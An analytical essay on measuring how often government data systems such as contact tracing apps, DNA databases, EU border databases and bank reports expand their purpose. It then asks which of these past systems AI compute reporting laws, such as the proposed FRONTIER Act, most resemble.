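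A list of systems that exist today is similarly flawed because it leaves out those that governments have abolished. Without the four abolished systems, the share in the example would be 6 in 16, or 38 percent. The researcher should instead start with all the systems launched in a given period, whether or not they still exist.

### Small samples and shared causes

Supporters of a proposal may point to a handful of similar systems, none of which expanded. Six such systems can't rule out a true expansion rate of about 39 percent at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that none of 6 independent systems expands is (1 − *p*)<sup>6</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 39 percent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the general limit, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> for *n* cases, to stop doctors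 from declaring a treatment harmless after trying it on a few patients. To show that the rate is below 10 percent, a supporter would need 29 systems without an expansion.

The same arithmetic applies to critics. If all six systems had expanded, the true rate could still be as low as 61 percent.

The limit also covers only the period of observation. Six systems that stayed narrow for two years together provide 12 system-years, which rule out only yearly rates above about 25 percent. At that rate, 92 percent of systems would expand within ten years if none were abolished. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how many patients it followed, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. For systems that officials have reason to keep quiet about, the last question may be the most important.

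These calculations treat each system as independent, but government systems often aren't. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agency heads to add, within 90 days, a routine use to their relevant notices that lets them send records to the Treasury to detect fraud and improper payments (text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, 2025). That November the Defense Department added this routine use to 18 systems at once (PRIA's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, 2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then changed three more systems and also revised their stated purpose (regreport.info's *3 CFPB records systems under revision to allow Treasury payments screening access*, 2025).

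If coders judged all 21 changes to be expansions of purpose, they would have 21 events from only one presidential decision. The count would fairly describe how many systems changed, but it would be poor evidence of how often such decisions occur, and a confidence interval that treated the 21 as independent would be much too narrow. A standard approximation is that a sample of *n* systems in groups of *m*, with a correlation of *ρ* between outcomes in the same group, is equivalent to about *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*] independent systems. Sixty systems in six groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 11.

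An order can also change many notices without changing any system. The Department of Defense's *Notice* on another of Trump's orders replaced the word "gender" with "sex" in 132 notices but did not change the underlying records. A program that counted revised notices as expansions would have recorded 132 false expansions that day.

Political changes like these also make it risky to project old rates forward. A further order from the White House (2025) told agencies to remove guidance that hindered the sharing of unclassified data, and to report which of their rules, including system notices, should be eliminated. Systems launched in 2005 have mostly operated under different instructions.

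### A protocol for a register of systems

A small team could build a usable register with the following steps.

1. **Fix the frame in advance.** Publish the list of systems, the launch years, the unit, the eligibility rule and the period of interest before looking up any outcomes. Include systems that no longer exist. If there are too many to investigate, choose a random sample.
2. **Use two coders.** They fill in the coding form separately, and a third person settles any disagreements.
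3. **Search equally hard for every system.** Check the same kinds of source for each, such as later notices, statutes, audits, court files and replies to information requests. A famous system should not get ten times the attention of an obscure one.
4. **Attach a dated source to every entry.** This includes entries for systems that stayed narrow. If the last good evidence about a system is an audit from 2019, observation stops in 2019.
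5. **Record what happened instead of expansion.** *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, a book on research methods, warns that negative cases are usually a mixture, and recommends studying each alternative outcome separately. The register should distinguish systems that are still running unchanged from those that governments abolished or merged.
6. **Keep an "unknown" category.** Use it whenever the sources can't show whether a system expanded.
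7. **Note shared causes.** Record the statute, order or court ruling behind each change, so that analysts can group systems that changed together.

Finding no evidence that a system expanded does not establish that it stayed the same, though coders will be tempted to enter "unchanged" in such cases. *Missing data as data* illustrates the problem with a crime survey. If 99 percent of a city's residents respond and report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare there, but the same result from 10 percent of residents is much weaker evidence. In the 20-system example, suppose the coders had found no evidence either way for three of the ten "unchanged" systems. The simple share that expanded would then lie between 30 and 45 percent, and the register should report that range.

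## What do counts of whole groups of systems show?

Nobody seems to have built such a register for surveillance systems in general. But some groups of systems are small enough that a researcher can first list every member and then look up what happened to each. These include national contact tracing apps, the DNA databases of the fifty US states, and the European Union's databases on travellers and asylum seekers. The available counts are rough, and some have to be pieced together from sources compiled for other reasons, but they include the uneventful systems that critics' lists leave out.

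### Thirty national contact tracing apps

Most of what scholars wrote about these apps in 2020 is of little use for counting cases of creep. In *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, Comer, Donelle and colleagues reviewed 226 academic and other publications from the first year of the pandemic, covering digital surveillance in 90 countries and regions. They found the discussion of creep "largely speculative". Writers recalled earlier emergencies, especially the one after September 2001, and considered whether the same might happen again.

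Lists of apps from that period are more useful because they can supply a denominator. AlgorithmWatch's *Digital contact tracing apps*, an early review of whether the apps worked, mentions a list of around 50 worldwide, 22 of them in the EU. Someone still has to find out what became of each app. The best attempt is *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), for which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, followed 34 countries from 2020 to 2023.

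The institute chose its countries by region, aiming for a mix of high, medium and low pandemic impact in each. It did not consider whether anyone later misused an app, so the 34 countries make a fair sampling frame. Four of them (Greece, Romania, Russia and the United States) never launched a national app, which leaves 30. A footnote in the same report gives the number without an app as three, but a denominator of 31 would hardly change the results.

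Singapore is the only one of the 30 (3 percent) where the institute reports that police used data from the national app in an investigation. China may be a second case, which would bring the rate to 7 percent. Its Health Code app restricted people's movements based on a green, yellow or red rating, and critics accused the authorities of using it to stop protests and watch activists.

The institute's summary mentions two more cases that don't belong in this count. German police used data in a murder investigation, but the data came from Luca, an app for checking in at restaurants and events, not from the national contact tracing app. In the United States, North Dakota's state app shared users' locations with Foursquare, a company that helps advertisers reach people in particular places. This use was a new purpose, but the app was not national and the new user was not the police.

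Other governments gave their apps new purposes unrelated to crime. Saudi Arabia turned its app, Tawakkalna, into a general digital identity system and received a United Nations public service award for it. India made Aarogya Setu into a national health app. With Singapore's, three of the 30 apps (10 percent) gained new purposes, and including China's would make it four (13 percent).

Italy, Türkiye and Singapore also added vaccine information to their apps. Under the rule about the narrowest wording, this is a new purpose, since proving that one has been vaccinated is not part of tracing contacts. Singapore is already in the total, so counting vaccine records would add Italy and Türkiye and raise it to at least five of 30, or 17 percent. There may be more, because the institute gives the three countries only as examples. Few people who warn about function creep have vaccine certificates in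 mind, so it seems better to report this figure separately.

### Closed apps and missing outcomes

Six countries closed their apps and deleted the data, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute: Australia, Canada, Estonia, Finland, France and India. England and Wales did the same, although officials may keep anonymous analytical data for up to 20 years. The report also lists India as a country that transformed its app. Perhaps the government ended the contact tracing and kept the app, but a coder would need to check. The institute's country pages record closure and deletion in a single field, which makes such cases hard to code correctly.

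Six countries closed their apps without any known reuse, not counting India and counting the United Kingdom based on England and Wales. For the other 23, excluding Singapore, the institute reports neither confirmed police use nor a closure that would rule out future use. If police used none of those 23 apps, the rate of police use is 3 percent, and if they used all of them, it is 80 percent. This range is narrower than the 2 to 100 percent for the 54 countries in the Freedom House survey, but still too wide to help a forecaster much.

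Even the 80 percent figure is correct only if the six closed apps kept their narrow purpose. A government that deleted its data in 2022 could have shared some of it with the police in 2021.

The count of known cases is probably too low. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *COVID-19 Data Explorer* (2023), which presents the underlying data, explains that the researchers looked for official policies in each country's own languages but relied on English-language media reports and research papers for what happened to the technologies afterwards. Those sources could easily have missed a scandal in Kyrgyzstan or Tunisia that they would probably have picked up in New Zealand.

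The civil liberties group Liberties provides a partial check for Europe. It looked back on a year of the apps used there and reported that, to the best of its knowledge, governments had not used them for mass surveillance. It also found no reports that governments had used the data to harass opponents and critics. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out unpublicized police use of an app in an ordinary investigation, such as a burglary.

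Most European apps also had short lives. The Irish Examiner's *Covid tracker apps being scaled down worldwide* cites Trinity College Dublin data showing that Ireland, Austria, Switzerland, Denmark, Poland, Slovenia and the Czech Republic had stopped exchanging the keys their apps needed to warn people. None of these seven countries is in the 34-country sample. By February 2023 every remaining country had left the EU gateway that let national apps exchange warnings, according to the European Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps*. Some left because they had stopped running an app, and others because the temporary law behind their app had ended.

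Closure is a competing risk, and these apps closed within about three years of launch. They can therefore show how often governments repurpose a system during a short emergency, but not what happens to a similar system that runs for fifteen years.

### Permission to share data

Counting privacy policies would give a much higher figure than counting police investigations. Top10VPN's *Privacy Risks of Contact Tracing Apps* analyzes 73 health certificate apps, 49 of which (67 percent) publicly stated that they would share users' information with law enforcement on request. These are different apps from the 30 above, so the gap between 67 and 3 percent does not measure how often permission to share data leads to police use. Reporting the 67 percent as a rate of function creep would mean counting standard legal wording that police may never have relied on.

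A promise not to share can be just as misleading, as Singapore's was. MIT Technology Review (2020) kept a tracker that rated each country's app on criteria such as limits on use and destruction of data. It raised India's rating for limits on use because the app's privacy policy now set them out. India's government later turned the app into a national health app. The rating was fair when the magazine gave it, but it covered only the policy in force at the time.

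Laws deserve more weight than privacy policies, and they varied a good deal. Hutler, Blasimme and colleagues compared nine countries in *Assessing the Governance of Digital Contact Tracing in Response to COVID-19* (2022). Australia, France, Italy and Switzerland passed rules that fitted their data protection laws and aimed to collect as little data as possible. Ghana, Israel, South Africa and South Korea relied on emergency powers, which let them collect large amounts of data centrally. The United States passed no national law on digital contact tracing.

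Deadlines in such laws are not always final. The Italian government's decree required officials to switch off the country's app, Immuni, by the end of 2020. Immuni was one of the apps that later stored vaccine information, so it must have stayed in use after that deadline. A coder who read only the decree would have recorded the app as closed.

### Check-in records

Australia's parliament gave its national app, COVIDSafe, some of the strictest legal protection of any national app, making unauthorized use or disclosure of the data a serious criminal offence. In the count of national apps, Australia is one of the six countries that closed their app without known reuse of the data, and that appears to be correct.

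But Australians also scanned QR codes at restaurants, performance venues and other public places, and the states kept those records separately. The Independent reported that police used them in multiple criminal investigations, although governments had promised that the information would serve only public health. The news site Crikey (2021) asked Australian authorities about police use of check-in data. A spokesperson for the Australian Capital Territory said the government would not disclose the data for other purposes unless a court ordered it to. The Australian Federal Police and the Northern Territory's health department did not reply by the deadline.

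Germany's case also involved check-in records. If the unit is everything a government used to trace contacts, not only the national app, Australia and Germany join Singapore as countries with police use, and the confirmed rate among the same 30 countries rises from 3 to 10 percent. The upper bound rises to 100 percent, because police may have used other contact tracing records even in countries that closed their national app.

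Police in the two countries may have turned to check-ins for several reasons. Australian law protected the app's data much more strongly. Check-in records were probably also more useful to detectives, since they placed a person at a venue at a certain time. And the Australian app was of little use to anyone, since in two years it identified only 17 contacts that human tracers had missed.

Technical design may have mattered too. The Ada Lovelace Institute came across no misuse of any app that used Apple and Google's system, which kept contact records on people's own phones. It also concluded that the apps governments repurposed were those with centralised data. This second finding is less certain because it depends on whether Singapore's TraceTogether counts as centralised. The institute calls the app decentralised at one point, since contacts stayed on the phone until an infected user agreed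 to upload them. But the government held each user's phone number and identity number, and could identify the contacts once they were uploaded.

The narrower finding about Apple and Google's system is more convincing, though it still relies on a lack of reported misuse. Hutler and colleagues found that twenty US states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia had released apps using the system by December 2020. Even if investigators confirmed that nobody had misused any of those 22 apps, that would only rule out a true misuse rate above 13 percent, assuming the 22 were independent.

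### DNA databases in fifty states

State DNA databases are easier to count than apps because legislatures publish their laws. A researcher can find out whom the police may sample without relying on news coverage. The fact sheets from the National Conference of State Legislatures (2016), which use data from 2013, list the rules for all fifty states.

By then every state took DNA from people convicted of certain crimes, and 48 took it after any conviction for a felony, a more serious crime. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 42 states also took it after convictions for at least some misdemeanours, which are lesser offences. New York and Wisconsin had passed laws covering nearly all misdemeanours. Thirty states had laws for taking DNA from people who had been arrested or charged but not yet convicted. Fifteen of these states covered all felony arrests, counting Florida,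 which was phasing in its rule by 2019.

Someone could quote a high figure of 48 states (96 percent) or a low figure of the two states (4 percent) that sampled for nearly everything. Neither figure measures expansion, because a law's scope in 2013 doesn't show how much it had changed. A state that covered every felony from the beginning, for example, had not expanded at all.

New York widened its list of crimes five times after it began in 1994. For other states, a researcher has to compare dated lists, which don't always agree. An earlier map from ProPublica shows Idaho, Nebraska and New Hampshire as the only states that didn't sample convicted felons in general. In the 2013 table, all three cover every felony, so they seem to have widened their laws in between. The exceptions in that table are Minnesota and Missouri, which weren't exceptions on the map. Either those two narrowed their laws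 or, more likely, the compilers classified the laws differently. The number of states that widened to all felonies is therefore between three and 48, and a researcher would have to read the original statutes to narrow it down.

The move from sampling on conviction to sampling on arrest is much better dated. Louisiana passed the first arrest law in 1997 and four other states followed before 2005, according to the National Institute of Justice. Another 23 had joined them by 2011, and Nevada and Wisconsin became the 29th and 30th in 2013. The table *State DNA Database Laws Qualifying Offenses* (2007) confirms part of this sequence. It showed no sampling on arrest in Alabama, Colorado or Florida in August 2007, and all three passed such laws in 2009. Apart from a few early adopters such as Louisiana, where sampling on arrest may have been part of the original scheme, these states began with convicted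 people and later added people who had only been arrested. About 30 of 50 states, or 60 percent, expanded their databases this way over roughly two decades.

### More people or a new purpose?

This expands coverage. Police still compare a known person's DNA with traces from crime scenes, as they did when the databases held only convicted people. Most of the British database's growth was also in coverage.

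A coder should judge whether DNA sampling at arrest is a new purpose by what officials do with the data, and that had not changed. Police still search the profiles against crime scene traces, and supporters of the laws promoted them as a way to solve and prevent crime. The argument for calling it a new purpose draws on *Maryland v. King* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court approved the sampling of people arrested for violent crimes as a legitimate booking procedure, comparable to taking fingerprints or photographs. On that account, the police take the sample to establish who is in custody, which is a different aim from solving old crimes.

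Even so, the growth was large. *National and State-Level Datasets of United States Forensic DNA Databases 2001–2025* (Pryor, Ranka and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the history of the national index, to which states send their profiles, from archived FBI web pages and published figures. The index held 54,313 profiles of arrested people in December 2006 and about 4.5 million in October 2021, about 83 times as many. In 16 of the states with arrest laws, people whom the courts cleared had to ask for their records to be removed, and they may not be much reassured that the purpose stayed the same.

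Familial searching is harder to classify. Police who find no exact match for a crime scene trace can look for a partial match, which may belong to a relative of the person they want. The Congressional Research Service's *DNA Testing in Criminal Justice* (2018) notes that some jurisdictions had started to use their databases for such searches. The aim is still to find out who left the trace, but the police now use a convicted person's profile to investigate relatives who may never have been arrested. Under the coding scheme this at least adds new targets, and two coders could reasonably disagree about whether it adds a new purpose.

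Pryor and colleagues coded familial searching in every state as permitted, prohibited or unspecified, with the last category covering states whose law is silent or ambiguous. These unspecified states are the hardest to count, because police there may run such searches without any new law. A count of states that permit familial searching could therefore miss some where police do it and include others where they never have.

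Actual use is generally difficult to check because, although the statutes are public, what police do under them often isn't. Only 29 of the fifty states published the number of arrested people in their databases. Murphy and Tong, whose study Pryor and colleagues draw on, asked all fifty for the sex and racial make-up of their databases, and seven provided it.

The thirty arrest laws were also far from independent decisions. In 2005 Congress passed a law that let states upload arrested people's profiles to the national index, and the Office of Justice Programs reports that 23 states passed arrest laws between 2006 and 2011. In January 2013 Congress also authorized grants to cover a state's first-year costs. If this common influence produced a correlation of only 0.2 between the states' outcomes, the fifty states would provide only about as much information as five independent systems. Still,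 twenty states had no such law in 2013, so federal encouragement did not lead every state to pass one.

### The EU's border and asylum databases

The EU has set up six large databases on people who cross its borders, claim asylum there or have a criminal record in a member state. No published study seems to have calculated an expansion rate for them, but their founding laws are public, and it is fairly easy to tell from those laws whether the police had access from the start or got it later.

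Four of the six systems provided for policing or criminal justice use from the beginning. The Schengen Information System, which opened in 1995, holds alerts on wanted people, stolen property and people who should be refused entry, and police have always used it. Between 2017 and 2019 the EU passed laws to create the Entry/Exit System for border crossings, ETIAS for travel authorizations, and ECRIS-TCN for finding the criminal records of non-EU citizens. The founding regulations of the first two gave police access, and the third was created as a criminal justice tool.

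Eurodac is the clearest case of expansion. A regulation passed in 2000 created it to store asylum seekers' fingerprints, so that governments could work out which country was responsible for each claim, and allowed data in the central database to be processed only for that purpose. It opened in January 2003. In June 2013 the EU passed a regulation that, from July 2015, let national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, search it under certain conditions in cases of terrorism and other serious crime. A 2024 regulation widened its purpose again, to include helping to control irregular migration.

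The EU authorized police access to Eurodac ten years and five months after the system opened. A study that followed every system for exactly ten years would have recorded Eurodac as narrow, whether it dated expansion from authorization or from first use.

Whether the Visa Information System counts as an expansion of purpose depends on the starting point. EU governments decided in 2004 to create it for exchanging data on visas. In 2008, three years before the system opened, they gave police access in a separate decision. That expanded the purpose set in 2004, but it didn't change the rules in force on opening day, and no traveller's data entered the system before the governments had decided on police access.

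One or two of the six databases, or 17 or 33 percent, gained police access after their founding. The other four had it from the start, so they could not gain it later. Among databases that began without police access, all gained it, but that is only one or two cases, depending on how the Visa Information System is classified. Even two cases are very weak evidence. If they were independent, two expansions out of two would still be compatible with a true rate as low as 22 percent.

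The sequence suggests that lawmakers began providing for police access earlier. They added it to Eurodac after the system had opened and to the Visa Information System before it opened, and they included it in the founding texts of the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS. This is close to what Bits of Freedom called inverted function creep. If this continues, fewer EU databases will count as expanding, but the people whose data they hold will be no better protected.

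### Criminal records and private buyers

Counts based on police access leave out reuse by companies. In *Criminal Data Function Creep*, Lageson (2026) compared public and private sources of criminal records for 104 people in New Jersey and conducted in-depth interviews. Officials had created the information to process criminal cases, and companies then used it to sell background reports and risk scores, which can affect whether a person gets a job or an apartment.

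Some of the data was wrong or misleading. In other cases people couldn't tell what the data was or where it came from. Many gave up trying to correct it. Lageson argues that the agencies that create the records and the companies that sell them both evade accountability. Under the coding scheme, the companies are new users, and screening job applicants is a new purpose if the founding purpose was to process cases.

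The study gives recent, detailed evidence of how reuse can harm people, but it provides no expansion rate. Its unit of analysis is the person rather than the system, and many of the 104 people's records presumably came from the same few court and police systems. Estimating a rate would require listing the criminal record systems of all fifty states and checking which ones supply data to commercial background reports. The rate might well be close to 100 percent, but Lageson's data can't show that.

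*Lessons from the App Store* also gives a reason to distrust the low figures for contact tracing apps. North Dakota's app shared locations with a private company, and the paper says a different company, which makes a privacy app, discovered this after choosing to investigate. Such sharing may go unnoticed because, unlike police use, it is unlikely to come out in court.

### Is there a single base rate?

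The results so far are as follows.

| Group | Event counted | Time observed | Known cases | What remains unknown | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National contact tracing apps in 30 countries | Police or intelligence use of app data | About 3 years at most | 1 (3 percent), or 2 with China | 23 countries; range 3 to 80 percent | Too low, because English-language sources miss cases |
| The same apps | Any new purpose, leaving out vaccine records | About 3 years at most | 3 (10 percent), or 4 with China | 21 countries; range 10 to 80 percent | Too low, especially for commercial reuse |
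| The same 30 countries, with check-in records | Police use | About 3 years at most | 3 (10 percent), or 4 with China | Most check-in systems; range 10 to 100 percent | Too low |
| DNA databases in 50 US states | Law extended from convictions to arrests, an expansion of coverage | About two decades, to 2013 | 30 (60 percent) | Little about the laws, much about their use | Small for the laws, but the states influenced one another |
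| Six EU databases | Police access added after the founding law | From about 1 year to 31 | 1 or 2 (17 or 33 percent) | Which law founded the Visa Information System | Low, because four had police access already |
| Criminal records of 104 people in New Jersey | Commercial reuse | Not a follow-up study | No rate | How many states' systems feed background reports | Cannot be judged |

The percentages range from 3 to 60, but averaging them would make no sense because the 60 percent measures legislatures adding more people to databases and the 3 percent measures police putting health data to a new use. Nobody has counted new purposes across the fifty DNA databases.

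Apps and EU databases can be compared more directly, since in both cases police gained access to data that officials had collected for something else. By mid-2023 the 30 apps had run for a combined total of fewer than 100 years, so one confirmed police use implies a rate of at least 1 percent a year. At exactly 1 percent, a system would have about a one-in-nine chance of expanding within twelve years, the time Eurodac took. That would make Eurodac's expansion somewhat surprising, but one database isn't enough to show that EU systems expand more readily than apps, and the true rate for apps could be much higher than 1 percent.

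The best evidence that rates really differ comes from comparing systems within the same country. Australian and German police obtained check-in records during the pandemic, but there is no confirmed report that either used data from the national contact tracing app. Within each country, the police, government and emergency were the same, so the difference probably had something to do with the systems themselves. The comparison covers only two countries and can't separate the effects of legal protection, technical design and how useful the data was. But it suggests that even contact tracing systems in a pandemic are too varied to share one base rate.

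The claim that monitoring systems usually expand is therefore true of state DNA laws, if broader coverage counts as expansion. Too many outcomes are missing to tell whether it is true of the apps. Among EU databases, it is true only of the one or two that began without police access.

The count for the apps would be the easiest to improve. Researchers could send the same questions, in the local language, to the health ministry and national police in each of the 23 countries, and check court records for any sign of app data. Each country whose status they settled would narrow the range by a little over three percentage points.

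## Which past systems is compute reporting like?

A law that makes AI developers report on their largest models creates a government database. The law is also a duty on companies, a safety rule and, for some of its supporters, a measure against weapons. Each description places it in a different group of past systems, and systems in some groups may have expanded their purpose more often than systems in others. A forecaster uses the base rate in one such group, called a *reference class*, to predict what will happen to a new system. The prediction may therefore depend on which group the forecaster chooses, which philosophers call the *reference class problem*.

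In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide a decision, including those that do not equate probability with frequency. Part of his answer is that a probability is always conditional on some description. The chance that a law expands could be 40 percent given that it sets up a government database and 10 percent given that it regulates companies, and both figures could be correct. But Hájek accepted that a practical problem remains, since a legislator voting on the law still needs to know which figure to rely on.

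The expansion rates for two groups of systems only loosely constrain the rate for systems that belong to both. For example, if 40 of 100 government databases expanded, 5 of 50 reporting duties on companies did, and ten systems belong to both groups, then between zero and five of those ten expanded. The rate for the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent.

Hans Reichenbach, who equated probability with frequency, advised using the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. That advice is hard to follow here because the narrowest class is compute reporting, which has very little history.

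### The rules in force in December 2026

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American, European and voluntary schemes have much the same requirements for developers. Developers have to write and publish a safety framework, assess the dangers of their models and take steps to reduce those dangers. The schemes differ more in which models and harms they cover.

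The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold. Since August 2025, companies have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of knowing that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, though the company can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk. Officials must keep what they learn confidential, which protects trade secrets but restricts how they use the information less than a closed list of permitted uses would.

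California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law, but officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. If a federal agency received one, a coder would record a new user, even though the founding law already allowed the transfer.

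Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties begin in January 2027. According to CSIS, it applies only to developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. An early version also required outside evaluation of models, but after fierce opposition, under the final text developers need only disclose whether they used it. Illinois has approved a similar bill that does require outside evaluation. Because legislators in these states have borrowed from one another, their laws will be no more independent than the states' laws on taking DNA at arrest.

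At the federal level, developers take part by choice. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order to set up a voluntary framework for contact between developers and the government before a model's release, according to the consultancy FGS Global (2026). Participating companies can give officials early access to their models. CSIS reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In September the leading labs also signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

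Voluntary testing agreements don't count as compute reporting, because a company can decline them. But officials who test a model may learn more about it than they would from any form. The agreements and general rules, such as the federal ban on disclosing trade secrets, determine what officials may do with the results. A researcher coding these cases would have to take the founding purpose from each agreement.

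### A federal bill, clause by clause

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national reporting duty. Members introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By then, Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen wrote that there were still no new laws. The House bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

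It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer would publish a report on each new model at release. It would also have 72 hours to tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If the incident put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

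Developers that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years would also have to send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models. Each year, they would have to hire an outside auditor and file a statement identifying their major owners. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, a licensed outside body would also examine their safety measures at least every six months.

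The bill's lists of required contents don't include the amount of compute. Under this bill, as under California's law, compute determines which developers have to report, and the reports are mostly about risk. The EU does ask for the amount of compute, as part of a model's technical documentation.

The bill restricts who may read the reports more than what readers may do with them. The Under Secretary would have to limit access to incident and risk reports to "personnel with a specific need to know the information", but the bill doesn't specify what they would need it for. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports, and the US Attorney General could ask for the outside bodies' unredacted findings. The bill would exempt those findings from freedom of information requests, but the exemption doesn't cover incident reports, which officials could withhold only under general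 exemptions. No clause bars other agencies from using the material for a different purpose.

The bill also lacks a clause stating what the reports are for. Its long title refers to "Federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier artificial intelligence", which could cover almost any use. A coder who follows the rule about the narrowest wording would instead use the definition of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion in property. Using the reports to assess a developer's taxes would then count as an expansion of purpose. A coder who used the long title might have trouble ruling out that tax assessment was part of the original purpose.

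Some uses that developers might dislike would be part of the law from the start. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the outside bodies would have to refer such cases within 72 hours. Stopping a model because of a report would therefore not count as an expansion, just as police searches don't count for the EU databases that always allowed them. The bill would also make this power the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. That would prevent officials from stretching older laws for the same purpose, but they could still use those laws if they gave a different reason, such as the security of military supplies.

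### Two executive orders and how to code them

The United States has already created and abolished one compute reporting duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies had to describe this work, say who possessed the finished weights and how the weights were protected, and give the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

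President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than a year after its deadline for imposing the duty. This counts as an abolition on the coding form. A coder who has no evidence of what officials did with the reports before then should enter "unknown". The revocation did not require officials to destroy the reports they already held.

Biden had based the first compute reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that Dwarkesh's essay gives as an example of a stretched power. A critic could therefore call the duty function creep in an older system. But the law's founding purpose, national defence, is probably too broad for a coder to say what would exceed it.

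The other order is Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued on 19 January 2021. Foreign hackers had been renting American cloud servers under false names to attack American targets. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them. Biden's 2023 order told the department to propose that cloud companies also report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that someone could use for cyberattacks. The January 2024 draft rule that Lu describes combined the requirements from both orders.

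Coders should agree that no expansion had taken place by January 2025, because the coding form excludes proposals and the rule was still a draft when Trump revoked Biden's order. They might disagree about whether the draft changed the purpose. A critic could say it did, because a measure against hackers became a plan to watch who trains AI. But Biden's order covered models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, so the rule would arguably have added new data and new targets to an effort against the same threat.

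By December 2026, the American reporting duty of 2024, the EU's rules and California's law had been in operation for a combined total of about three years. Even if no official has put any of the reports to a new use, that is only enough to rule out rates above about one expansion per system per year. A forecaster therefore has to use a broader class of past systems.

### Reports from banks

American banks have reported on their customers since Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, and since the 1990s they have also had to report transactions that look suspicious. The Treasury now receives more than 20 million cash reports a year.

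The 1970 law stated that the records were for criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. In October 2001, 31 years later, Congress added intelligence work against international terrorism, which counts as an expansion of purpose under the coding scheme. The original wording was so broad that many other uses, including tax collection, could never have counted as expansions.

Developers' reports to a government differ importantly from bank reports because a developer reports on itself and knows what it has sent, while a bank reports on somebody else, usually without that person's knowledge. A cloud company that reports on its customers is much more like a bank.

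### Chemical and nuclear declarations

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, companies that make or use certain chemicals declare them to their governments. Governments pass the information to an international organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors can check it. Under the treaty, the organisation may ask only for information it needs for its treaty duties. This limits how the information is used more clearly than anything in the FRONTIER Act does, although each government also holds its companies' declarations under its own laws.

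Nuclear safeguards show how a declaration system can grow without changing its purpose. States that have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that none of it goes into weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the facilities it declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement under which states declare much more, from uranium mines to research that involves no nuclear material, and give inspectors wider access. The aim was still to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, so a coder would record new data and more coverage.

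Something similar could happen to compute reporting. If an undeclared model caused a serious accident, regulators who couldn't independently check developers' reports would have a strong argument for inspecting data centres for the same purpose as before. Because the nuclear case is well known for this change, it shows how such growth might happen but not how often it does.

### Safety reports

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration may not use the reports to punish pilots unless a report concerns an accident or a crime. The system was designed this way because people are less willing to report their mistakes to someone who might punish them.

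The incident reports in the FRONTIER Act resemble these in content, but state attorneys general who opt in would receive them and could also sue developers for violating the reporting rules. In this respect the bill is more like ordinary American workplace safety law, which requires employers to report a worker's death within eight hours to the agency that can fine them.

### What happened to one company's census forms

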